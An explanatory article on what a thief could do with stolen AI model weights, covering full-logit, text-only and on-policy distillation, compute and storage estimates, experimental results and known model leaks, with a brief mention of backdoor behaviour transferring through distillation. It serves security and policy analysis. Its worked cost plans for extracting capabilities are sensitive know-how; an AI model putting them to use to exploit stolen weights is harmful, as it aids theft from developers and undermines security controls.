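# What stolen AI model weights are worth beyond running the model: distillation, further training, synthetic data and study of the internals

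## What a thief of model weights holds, and what is missing

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, has the model and can run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access through an API, an interface through which customers send prompts to the model. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

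A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model, either to save the cost of training one or to do something the developer forbids. Discussions of weight theft mostly focus on this use, but the thief can also use the weights to develop other models. They can train a new model to imitate the stolen one (distillation), train the stolen model further, use it to write training data in bulk, or study its internals for signs of how the developer made it. The value of these uses depends first on what the thief has.

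### From text to probabilities

On disk, a model is a large but ordinary file. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model in December 2023 by posting a link to an 87 GB torrent, and explained what was in it three days later (Willison, *Mixtral of experts*). The file consists almost entirely of numbers arranged in tables.

A language model reads and produces tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. A small separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 100,000 entries or more, and hands the model each token's number in the list. The model turns each number into a row of values and passes the rows through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the values by its weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. At the far end comes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a formula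 named softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the vocabulary has only three entries, and the logits are 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Perth". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, so the probabilities come to 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. The software picks a token according to these odds, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

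When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, someone who reads the answer sees only "Canberra", while someone who holds the weights can also see that "Sydney" was the runner-up and by how much. The weights give this information at every position in every text. Forms of distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from an old one (the teacher), differ in how much of this information they use. In text-only distillation, the student learns from the teacher's written answers, which are usually all that paid access provides. In full-logit distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

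### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens of text. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which holds most of what the finished system will know but only continues text. It may well continue a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer.

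All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, targeted set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Resuming next-token training of an existing model on new text is instead called continued pretraining. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A base model and the assistant made from it are checkpoints with the same arrangement of weights but different values.

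### What the theft includes

A thief is most likely to get the final checkpoint, possibly in compressed form, because the developer has to copy it to every group of machines that serves customers. The thief would also want two small files: the configuration, which lists such things as the number of layers and their width, and the tokenizer, which converts between pieces of text and the numbers the model processes. An intruder who reaches research storage might also find the base model or an intermediate checkpoint, either of which can be a better starting point for further training than a finished assistant.

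Opinions differ on how much of the architecture the weights reveal. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a theft reveals the architecture but not much else. Sella Nevo, who directs a research center at the policy institute RAND, was more cautious in a 2024 interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that a thief may need the exact architecture and cannot always infer it fully from the weights. If the tables in the stolen file are named, their names and dimensions reveal most of the design. But the dimensions do not show every detail of the arithmetic between one table and the next, and a thief without the configuration or the developer's code has to find those details by trial and error. Nevo counts this among the "small potatoes" compared with producing the weights, which seems right for a competent team.

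### What stays behind

A thief who copies weights from a serving machine usually doesn't get the materials used to train the model, because running it doesn't require them. These materials include the training data, the training code and the reinforcement learning tasks, which consist of problems, simulated environments and programs that grade the attempts. Nevo mentioned a rumor that the training data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, exceeded ten terabytes.

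Less obviously, the thief also lacks the optimizer state. The optimizer is the routine that decides how far to move each weight at each training step, and the common kinds keep two running averages for every weight. Developers save these averages so they can resume an interrupted run exactly where it stopped. A thief who trains the model further has to start them from scratch.

The thief also lacks the records of failed experiments. The weights come from the recipe that worked and hold no trace of the dozens that did not. Spending by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of the scale of this work. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of training compute for the final run of its V3 model and noted that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares that figure with an analysts'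 estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total spending on hardware. Hardware serves many purposes, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the cost of the failures, but the final run was a small part of the total spending.

Banerjee remarks that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's technical secrets as well. Such an attacker is better off than the one considered here, who has only the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.

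### Memory and compute

To run a model at reasonable speed, its holder must load the weights into the memory of specialized chips. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, a model with one trillion parameters (roughly another word for weights) takes up 2 terabytes. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 0.5 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 25 chips at 16 bits and seven at 4 bits. Running the model also takes memory for the text being processed.

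Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient (the direction in which to move it), and 12 for the optimizer's two averages and a more precise copy of the weight. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory for processing the training text. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need less memory.

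A rule of thumb gives the approximate compute a model needs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token. In many large models they are a small share of the total, because the layers contain many alternative blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which calculates how a change in each layer's inputs and in each weight would alter the error. The rule leaves out some of the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

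A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would take 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to pretrain on 20 trillion tokens. Using the finished model to generate a trillion tokens, or to score a trillion tokens of someone else's text, would take 2 × 50 billion × 1 trillion, or 10²³ FLOP. That is a sixtieth of the pretraining compute, for more text than most fine-tuning could use. Generating takes the same amount of arithmetic as scoring but is slower in practice, because the tokens have to be produced one after another.

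Training a large model costs far more than running it. In the 2024 interview, Nevo cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens to run a large language model. At that rate, a billion tokens cost under $5,000. These prices are old, but the gap between the two costs makes weights worth stealing, and it benefits a thief who wants the model for distillation or synthetic training data as much as one who wants a chatbot.

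### Weights and know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote their report about a different target for theft, algorithmic insights, which they define as the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, excluding weights. Someone who steals weights can immediately run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it with no further research. A stolen insight can't be deployed by itself, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to their own equipment. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge some insights more valuable strategically than any single model.

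They add that an insight is worth little to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to act on it, while using weights requires much less.

The contrast holds better for a thief who only runs the model than for one who trains with it. If a student model in the thief's own architecture learns the stolen model's abilities, the thief has a model that the original developer never built and can use it as the starting point for the next. Training data written by the stolen model also stays useful after that model is out of date. The weights then provide some of the reusable advantage that the RAND report attributes to know-how. The condition attached to that advantage also applies, because distillation and further training require compute, data and skilled people in a way that running a chatbot does not. The RAND report acknowledges in a footnote that weights can reveal some of the innovations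 behind them, though how much they reveal is disputed.

How much of the developer's lasting advantage a thief gains from the weights depends partly on time. Rodriguez suggested to Nevo that the next generation of models would soon overtake a stolen one, and Nevo replied that the theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model, if it speeds up AI research, but expects the weights themselves to offer little research insight. His list of motives includes selling the model, removing its safeguards and publishing it out of conviction, but not distillation.

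### What evidence there is

Almost everything known about these uses comes from people who had a right to the model, or at least an account with its developer. Research on open-weight models comes closest to a thief's situation, because users of those models hold the same kind of file. Findings about how to retrain or distill them should apply to stolen models with little change. However, published models come with documentation and ready-made software, and the strongest closed models may be larger and have unfamiliar designs.

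Developers also distill their own models. Because they have the original data, code and staff, their results show what the methods achieve in the best conditions, which is more than a thief can count on. Results from distillation through paid access understate what a thief could do, because the student model learns only from the teacher's text. Such distillation happens on a large scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Firms that put this much effort into getting less than the weights provide would presumably use the weights if they had them.

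A search of web and news reports found no confirmed case of anyone stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, and therefore none of a thief distilling or retraining one. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since both thief and victim have reasons to keep quiet. In a widely reported incident in April 2026, a group gained unauthorized use of Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Fortune's article does not mention copying of weights.

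Hackers have stolen lesser models. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) reports that hackers broke into the server of NovelAI, a subscription service, in October 2022, three days after it began to offer anime-style images, and released both the model and its training code. The model was closed and commercial, but it was an image generator built on the public model Stable Diffusion. Other people may have used the stolen model in their own work. In an unverified anecdote from the discussion thread *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of a later image model says that the stolen model was not the base but could have come in through merges, which blend several models' weights, and that they had forgotten which models they merged.

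Nevo knew of two leaks of language models by August 2024. One was Meta's first Llama model, which leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving it to almost any researcher who asked. The other was Miqu, which appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized copy of an old Mistral model. Even so, early tests by hobbyists, summarized in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, mostly put it level with or above Mistral's best open-weight model.

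Hobbyists then modified the model on a small scale, as a thief might on a large one. They converted the compressed weights back to a 16-bit format, and ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full* is a fine-tune of the result, so the lack of the original data and code did not prevent further training. It is harder to tell whether the training helped, because the published scores compare two prompt formats and include no figure for Miqu before the fine-tuning. Another derivative, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, stacks three overlapping runs of Miqu's layers into a 120-layer model and required no training. Its page recommends using Mistral's newer official models, which it describes as better.

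## Training a new model on the stolen model's full output probabilities

In full-logit distillation, a thief would run the stolen model (the teacher) over a large body of text to get its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. The thief would then train a new model (the student), of whatever size and design they choose, on the same text until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. The text can come from anywhere, including ordinary web pages, because the teacher only has to assign probabilities to it. The simple form of the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, since otherwise their lists of probabilities don't line up.

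The evidence comes from open-weight models, small research models and developers' own larger models. Most of the controlled experiments used teachers far smaller than the models most worth stealing, so the benefit from a stolen model may be larger or smaller than those experiments found.

### The distillation loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. In ordinary pretraining, the loss at each position is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gave to the token x that actually came next. Distillation uses a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

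KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

Here p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because p(i) weights each term, the divergence rises most when the student gives low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. The reversed form, KL(q ‖ p), weights the terms by the student's probabilities and is common when the student generates the training text itself.

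Many versions first divide both models' logits by a temperature τ:

p_τ(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

loss = τ² KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. The logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Perth" gave probabilities of 88%, 12% and 1%. At a temperature of 2 they give 69%, 25% and 6%, so the less likely words count for more in training. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) explains that flattening also shrinks the updates to the student, and that the factor τ² compensates for this.

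There is no agreed best temperature. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets it separately for each token, using a low temperature where student and teacher disagree most, to give a sharp correction, and a high one where they already agree. Several of the larger pretraining experiments leave it at 1.

The method in this form dates from 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Researchers had compressed models by training small ones to imitate large ones since at least 2006. Hinton and his co-authors had the student match softened probabilities, typically alongside the correct labels, and the literature calls the information in the ratios between wrong answers "dark knowledge". Current practice keeps the combination:

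total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

With λ = 1 the student learns only from the teacher, and with λ = 0 the teacher plays no part.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some point in a text the teacher divides its probability among four tokens, A to D, and the student assigns them different probabilities. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.22, using natural logarithms. To lower the loss, the training algorithm uses the loss's gradient with respect to each of the student's logits. At a temperature of 1, this gradient is the student's probability for the token minus the target. The target is the teacher's probability in full-logit distillation. In text-only distillation, it is 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for every other token. The last column assumes the teacher generated A.

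| Token | Teacher | Student | Gradient with full probabilities | Gradient with A as the only label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so both methods raise A. The label pushes A up twice as hard as the full probabilities do, and would keep pushing until the student gave it a probability of 1, well above the teacher's 0.70. The label also pushes B, C and D toward zero, although the teacher gives B a probability of 0.20. The full probabilities barely change C, because the student already has it nearly right, and push down D, which the student rates ten times too high.

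With enough text, the labels would contain the same information as the full probabilities. If the teacher continued the same passage many times, it would write A in 70% of cases, B in 20% and so on, and the gradients would average out to the values in the full-probability column. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text in this way, as an estimate of the full-vocabulary loss from sampled tokens. But a long passage almost never recurs in training data, so the student trains on only one sampled token for each context. In 1% of cases that token is D, and the update pushes the student strongly toward a token that the teacher rarely writes.

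Full probabilities give the new model directly the average that sampled text only approaches over many samples. Each token therefore carries less noise, but this advantage should shrink as the supply of teacher text grows. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed APIs do not expose logits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remaining option, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

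### Distillation against ordinary pretraining

Scoring the text with the teacher takes compute, so a richer signal per token does not guarantee a better model for the same total compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured when distillation is worth the compute. Working at Apple, they trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They judged each model by its cross-entropy, the ordinary loss averaged over text the model has not seen, where lower is better.

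To separate the causes, they varied the students first and then the teachers. They used each of six teachers, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, to train students of many sizes at four fixed levels of compute. Then they trained students of four sizes, up to 1.82 billion parameters, using teachers of many sizes and training lengths. They trained the students on the teacher's probabilities alone, at a temperature of 1. In side experiments, this temperature produced the best students, and adding the ordinary loss made no significant difference.

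The results fit one formula, usually to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the cross-entropies of the student and teacher, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the cross-entropy the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The student's cross-entropy is therefore the teacher's plus a penalty for imperfect imitation, and the last bracket makes that penalty shrink as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The teacher's size and training length matter only through L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their cross-entropies are equal.

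Ordinary pretraining always gives a better student than distillation if the compute budget also has to cover training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better student up to a level of compute that grows with the student's size, and beyond that level ordinary pretraining is better. A developer who wants one small model therefore has no reason to train a large one first. A thief already has the large model without having trained it, so distillation can be the better choice.

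The limit exists because a model trained on enough real text approaches the best quality its size allows, while a distilled student is limited by its teacher's errors unless the teacher is ideal for it. A stolen teacher therefore reduces the training a student of a given size needs to reach a given quality, but doesn't raise the best quality that student could eventually reach.

Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students outperform their teachers, ending with a lower cross-entropy, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. The imitation penalty in their formula is always positive, so the formula can't give a student a lower cross-entropy than its teacher and captures this effect only approximately.

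The teachers in the Apple experiments were base models, trained on the same kind of text that they then scored. A thief will most likely have a finished assistant, whose post-training has shifted its probabilities away from those of ordinary web text. If how well a model teaches depends on its cross-entropy on the training text, the assistant is probably a worse teacher than its own base model for most of a pretraining corpus, and perhaps a better one for conversations and worked solutions. The thief could check this with little compute by running the model over samples of each.

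### The capacity gap

In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, after which the student got worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. The formula shows how this can happen. As L_T falls, the first term falls with it, but the imitation penalty rises because a stronger teacher is harder for the student to match. Eventually the penalty rises by more than the first term falls. The KL divergence between student and teacher did grow steadily as the teachers improved.

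The best teacher for a larger student has a lower cross-entropy, so a stolen frontier model suits a large student better and may be a poor teacher for a small one. Developers can choose among several teachers, but a thief with only one stolen model has to adapt the student to it.

Lu and Liu of Princeton found a similar reversal on benchmarks in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026). They trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student over 50 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3% over ordinary pretraining. The same teacher trained on 300 billion tokens raised it by only 2.8%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on as many tokens raised it by 4.3%.

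These are relative gains on a baseline accuracy of about 40%, so the largest is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried six values of λ for every teacher and reported the best, which slightly overstates the benefit of distillation. But the reversal also appears in a less noisy measure. On text from 11 other collections, the gain from the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 8.9% and then fell to 7.2%.

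The same experiments showed that a teacher can help even if it is no stronger than the student. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, was smaller and trained on less text than the student, but still raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%. A teacher with the student's size and training length, differing only in its random starting point, raised it by 1.5%. Weak teachers helped only when λ was low, so that most of the training signal came from the real text. In general, Lu and Liu found that mixing real text with distillation worked better than pure distillation, while Busbridge and colleagues found little difference. The two papers also disagree about what makes a good teacher. In the Princeton experiments, a teacher's cross-entropy predicted how well the student would handle the same kind of text, but not its results on other text or on benchmarks.

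Yuan and colleagues at Baidu used DeepSeek V3.1 Base as the teacher. It is an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which makes it closer in scale to a model worth stealing. Their student had 24 billion parameters, 4.5 billion of them active. They trained two copies on the same 100 billion tokens. One learned to predict the actual next token, and the other learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 256 highest-rated tokens at each position.

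The copy trained on the real text did much better at hard reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, it solved 13% at the first attempt, against 3% for the distilled copy, which had barely improved on its starting score. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the copy trained on the real text solved 23% of the problems when given 128 attempts at each, and the distilled copy solved none. The distilled copy scored one or two points higher on some tests of common sense, factual recall, reading comprehension and simple programming.

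This is evidence against distillation, but the student and its training text were both unusual. Yuan and colleagues had made the student by repeatedly cutting parts out of an earlier DeepSeek model and repairing the damage with distillation, using 1.4 trillion tokens in all. It may have had little left to gain from further distillation. The training text included synthetic material and was rich in mathematics and code, so the real tokens were unusually good training targets. When Yuan and colleagues used the real tokens for mathematics and code and the teacher's probabilities for everything else, the student did better overall than with either method alone. A thief without the developer's training data would have to find text of similar quality, because a teacher's probabilities on mediocre text are a poor substitute for it.

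### What a run costs

Busbridge and colleagues estimate the compute for distillation as

FLOP ≈ 3 F(N_S) D_S + F(N_T) D_S + 3 F(N_T) D_T

where F(N) is the cost of one forward pass per token and D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on. The three terms cover training the student, scoring its text with the teacher, and training the teacher. The developer has already paid for the last.

A student with 30 billion parameters might train on 2 trillion tokens scored by a stolen teacher with 100 billion active parameters. With the usual approximation that F(N) is 2N, training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Scoring the tokens with the teacher takes 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion, or 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, a thousand of them would finish both in about 22 days. If the teacher was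 trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much as the whole distillation run.

The thief could instead use the same 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP for ordinary pretraining of the same student on 4.2 trillion tokens. Distillation is the better use of that compute only if the teacher's scores help the student more than doubling the text would. It's hard to predict this confidently from the scaling law, because the largest models it was based on had less than half as many parameters as this student. The case for distilling is stronger if the thief is short of good text rather than chips, or wants several students, since a single set of saved scores can train them all.

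### Storing the probabilities

Saving the scores takes a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per score, the full logits take up 256 kilobytes for each token of text. A trillion tokens would need 256 petabytes, and the 2-trillion-token run above would need 512. Practitioners therefore save only a small part of each distribution or none of it.

The most common shortcut is to store only the k highest scores. With k = 256, and 4 bytes for each token's ID plus 2 bytes for its score, storage falls to about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 1.5 petabytes per trillion tokens. This discards the tail of the distribution. If the worked example kept only A and B, rescaled to add up to 1, the targets would be 0.78 and 0.22, and the gradient would become (−0.38, 0.18, 0.10, 0.10). Training would then push C down as hard as D, even though the student's probability for C was already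 almost right.

Yuan and colleagues point out that cutting the tail can even reverse the training signal. When the token that actually comes next in the text is not among the k most probable, its target is zero, so training pushes the student away from it, while ordinary pretraining would push the student toward it. This plausibly affects rare names and numbers. A larger k makes such conflicts less common but requires more storage and gives a more diffuse target. According to Yuan and colleagues, Liquid AI's LFM2 models use a partial remedy, in which the student also learns how much probability the kept tokens should have in total. In the example, it would learn that A and B together should have 90%, which leaves 10% for the other tokens.

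Another approach is to draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Google did this for Gemma 3, sampling 256 tokens at each position. With suitable weighting, random draws match the teacher's full distribution on average, including the tail, while keeping only the highest scores never does. However, random draws add noise, and a single draw per position would be as noisy as a written label. With 256 independent draws, the estimate for a token with a true probability of 0.20 will typically be within about 0.025 of that value, and a token with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear at only about one position in 40.

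A thief can also avoid storing the teacher's scores by running the teacher alongside the student and discarding the scores once the student has used them. This preserves the full signal, but the teacher takes up memory and computing time throughout the run (more than half of the computing time in the example above), and the thief has to repeat the scoring for every new student and every further pass over the text. Some on-the-fly methods also truncate the scores. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that several techniques keep only the teacher's most likely tokens to save compute as well as storage.

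### Full probabilities against the teacher's text

For someone who could distill the model through an API instead, the value of stealing the weights is the improvement over distilling from text alone. A comparison with ordinary pretraining doesn't measure that improvement.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*. They trained students on tokens sampled from the teacher, on the teacher's full probabilities, or on a mixture of the two. The scores below are benchmark averages, in percent. The first two rows cover knowledge and general reasoning, the third mathematics and the fourth programming.

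| Teacher and student | Teacher's text | Full probabilities | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | 16.42 | 23.25 | 26.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.45 | 51.87 | 55.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | 52.41 | 53.46 | 55.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 44.66 | 46.76 | 47.89 |

The Llama student averaged 6.83 points higher when trained on full probabilities than when trained on text, while the larger Qwen student averaged 0.59 points lower. The Llama figure needs some caution because the student trained on text scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing, on the two multiple-choice tests in that average. The comparison is therefore partly with a student that learned almost nothing.

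Training on labels as well as the full probabilities works better than training on the probabilities alone, even though labels contain less information. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between training and use. During training the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, and one wrong token can spoil everything after it. They use "bridges" for places where the next token has to be exact, such as a plus or minus sign in a derivation, and "gardens" for places where several words would do. At a bridge, a label concentrates the student on one safe token, while full probabilities leave some weight on dangerous alternatives. In a garden, the full probabilities preserve useful variety. Adding labels made the students match the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but it reduced the extra error that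 appeared when they continued their own. Having the teacher score the student's own text addresses the same problem more directly but takes more computation.

Someone with the weights can train a student on both the model's text and its full output probabilities, while a customer has only the text. Comparing the first and last columns of scores puts that advantage at 9.9 points for the Llama student and between 2.7 and 3.3 for the others. Some of it comes from tuning, because the last column uses the most elaborate of several mixtures. A plain mixture in fixed proportions beat text alone by 7.8 points with Llama and 1.1 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student.

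*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a student model learns from its teacher's text alone, though only for a backdoor (an implanted behavior that a particular trigger sets off) and not for general ability. Students trained only on text acquired 77% of the effect that full distillation produced in a Qwen model and 49% in a Llama model. With three runs of each, these percentages are imprecise, and in one of the Qwen runs the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

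The kind of text can matter more than the choice between text and probabilities. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) distilled a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, into smaller student models to sort financial headlines into 35 classes. The students were pruned versions of the teacher, and pruning had destroyed much of their general knowledge. Training them to match the teacher's probabilities on the class labels alone damaged that knowledge further, whereas matching the probabilities on both the teacher's written reasoning and the labels restored some of it. Training on the labels as plain text left it about the same, but that method changed only a small set of added weights, which limited the damage it could do. A thief who stole a model that writes out its reasoning could collect both the full reasoning and the probabilities behind it, whereas some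 closed services show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

A thief who wants only a pleasant chatbot has little need of logits, because training on the teacher's text alone can work well for easier targets. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewarded the student when the second model could not tell them apart. Their student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a test in which another model graded answers to everyday chat requests. Scores on such a test depend on style and general helpfulness, and a student can probably reach parity on it long before it matches the teacher on difficult work.

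Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025) report the most contrary result in *BRIDGE*, where a text-only method beat logit matching for students with fewer than a billion parameters. They paid for GPT-4's explanations of its answers to a small, carefully chosen part of a dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant model on them. The students then trained on the assistant's explanations of the whole dataset. Across medical, legal and financial tests, these students averaged 31% to 34%. Students that matched a 7-billion-parameter model's logits averaged 25% to 28%, and those trained directly on GPT-4's text did about the same.

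Le and colleagues conclude that access to logits does not inherently make for better distillation, but their experiment is not strong enough evidence for such a general claim. The logit students learned from the logits of the much weaker 7-billion-parameter model rather than GPT-4's, and they went without the explanations and preliminary instruction training that the BRIDGE students received. Random guessing would score roughly 28% on these tests, so the logit method hardly worked at all, and its failure here is little evidence of how useful logits could be in a better pipeline.

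*BRIDGE* shows that the choice of examples, written explanations and an assistant model of intermediate size can together help more than logits that are used badly. A thief could use all of these along with the logits. The method exists because queries to GPT-4 cost money, while a local model can explain as many examples as its owner likes. A thief could run the stolen teacher locally and gain the same advantage.

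### Which developers do it

Several developers pretrain smaller models on a larger model's output probabilities. Yuan and colleagues list the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and every released size of Gemma 3. Busbridge and colleagues add Apple's foundation models and Google's Gemini family. For Minitron and Ministral 3, Nvidia and Mistral combined distillation with pruning. They cut a large model down and then distilled the original into what remained. For Minitron, Nvidia used a small fraction of the original training data to do this. Both developers found that pure distillation could work better than mixing it with the ordinary loss.

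These developers had advantages that a thief may lack, including compatible tokenizers and a choice of teachers. Results have also been mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liu and co-authors in which distillation produced less capable models than ordinary pretraining.

Lu and Liu observe that recent industrial models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, rely mainly on text written by a teacher model. All three developers have the weights of their own large models, so they could use the full probabilities instead. Their preference for text suggests that the extra information in the probabilities is often not worth the storage and engineering, or that text is easier to check, filter and reuse. A thief would face the same trade-off with fewer engineers.

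## Using the stolen model to score a student's own attempts

A student trained only on a teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 blog post *On-Policy Distillation* points out that the student learns in contexts the teacher often reaches, rather than those it reaches itself. Even if the student made a mistake at only one token in a thousand, about 86% of its 2,000-token solutions would contain at least one. A strong teacher's text contains few mistakes, so it gives the student few examples of how to recover.

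Full-logit distillation has the same weakness if the text comes from the teacher or the web. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. Developers use it widely in post-training, and most of the evidence comes from their reports and from experiments on small open-weight models. In that work, the teacher and student usually came from the same model family, an advantage a thief would lack if their student had a different design.

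### How the scoring works

The training loop has four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a full response, choosing tokens according to its own probabilities.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the response in one forward pass, which gives its probability for each token the student wrote.
3. The training algorithm compares the two models' probabilities at every position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.
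4. The updated student writes new responses, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the student has to multiply 17 by 24. It correctly writes that 17 × 20 is 340, but then that 17 × 4 is 78, when the answer is 68. Treating each number as one token, say the student gave "78" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01. The score for a token y is

A = log p(y) − log q(y)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, both given all the text so far. Here A is log(0.01 / 0.5), or about −3.9 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The update lowers the probability of "78" in that position in proportion to this penalty. The correct "340" gets a score near zero if both models considered it likely. A positive score, for a token that the teacher rates higher than the student does, makes the token more probable.

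Averaged over the tokens the student might have written, the penalty is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q(i) log [q(i) / p(i)]

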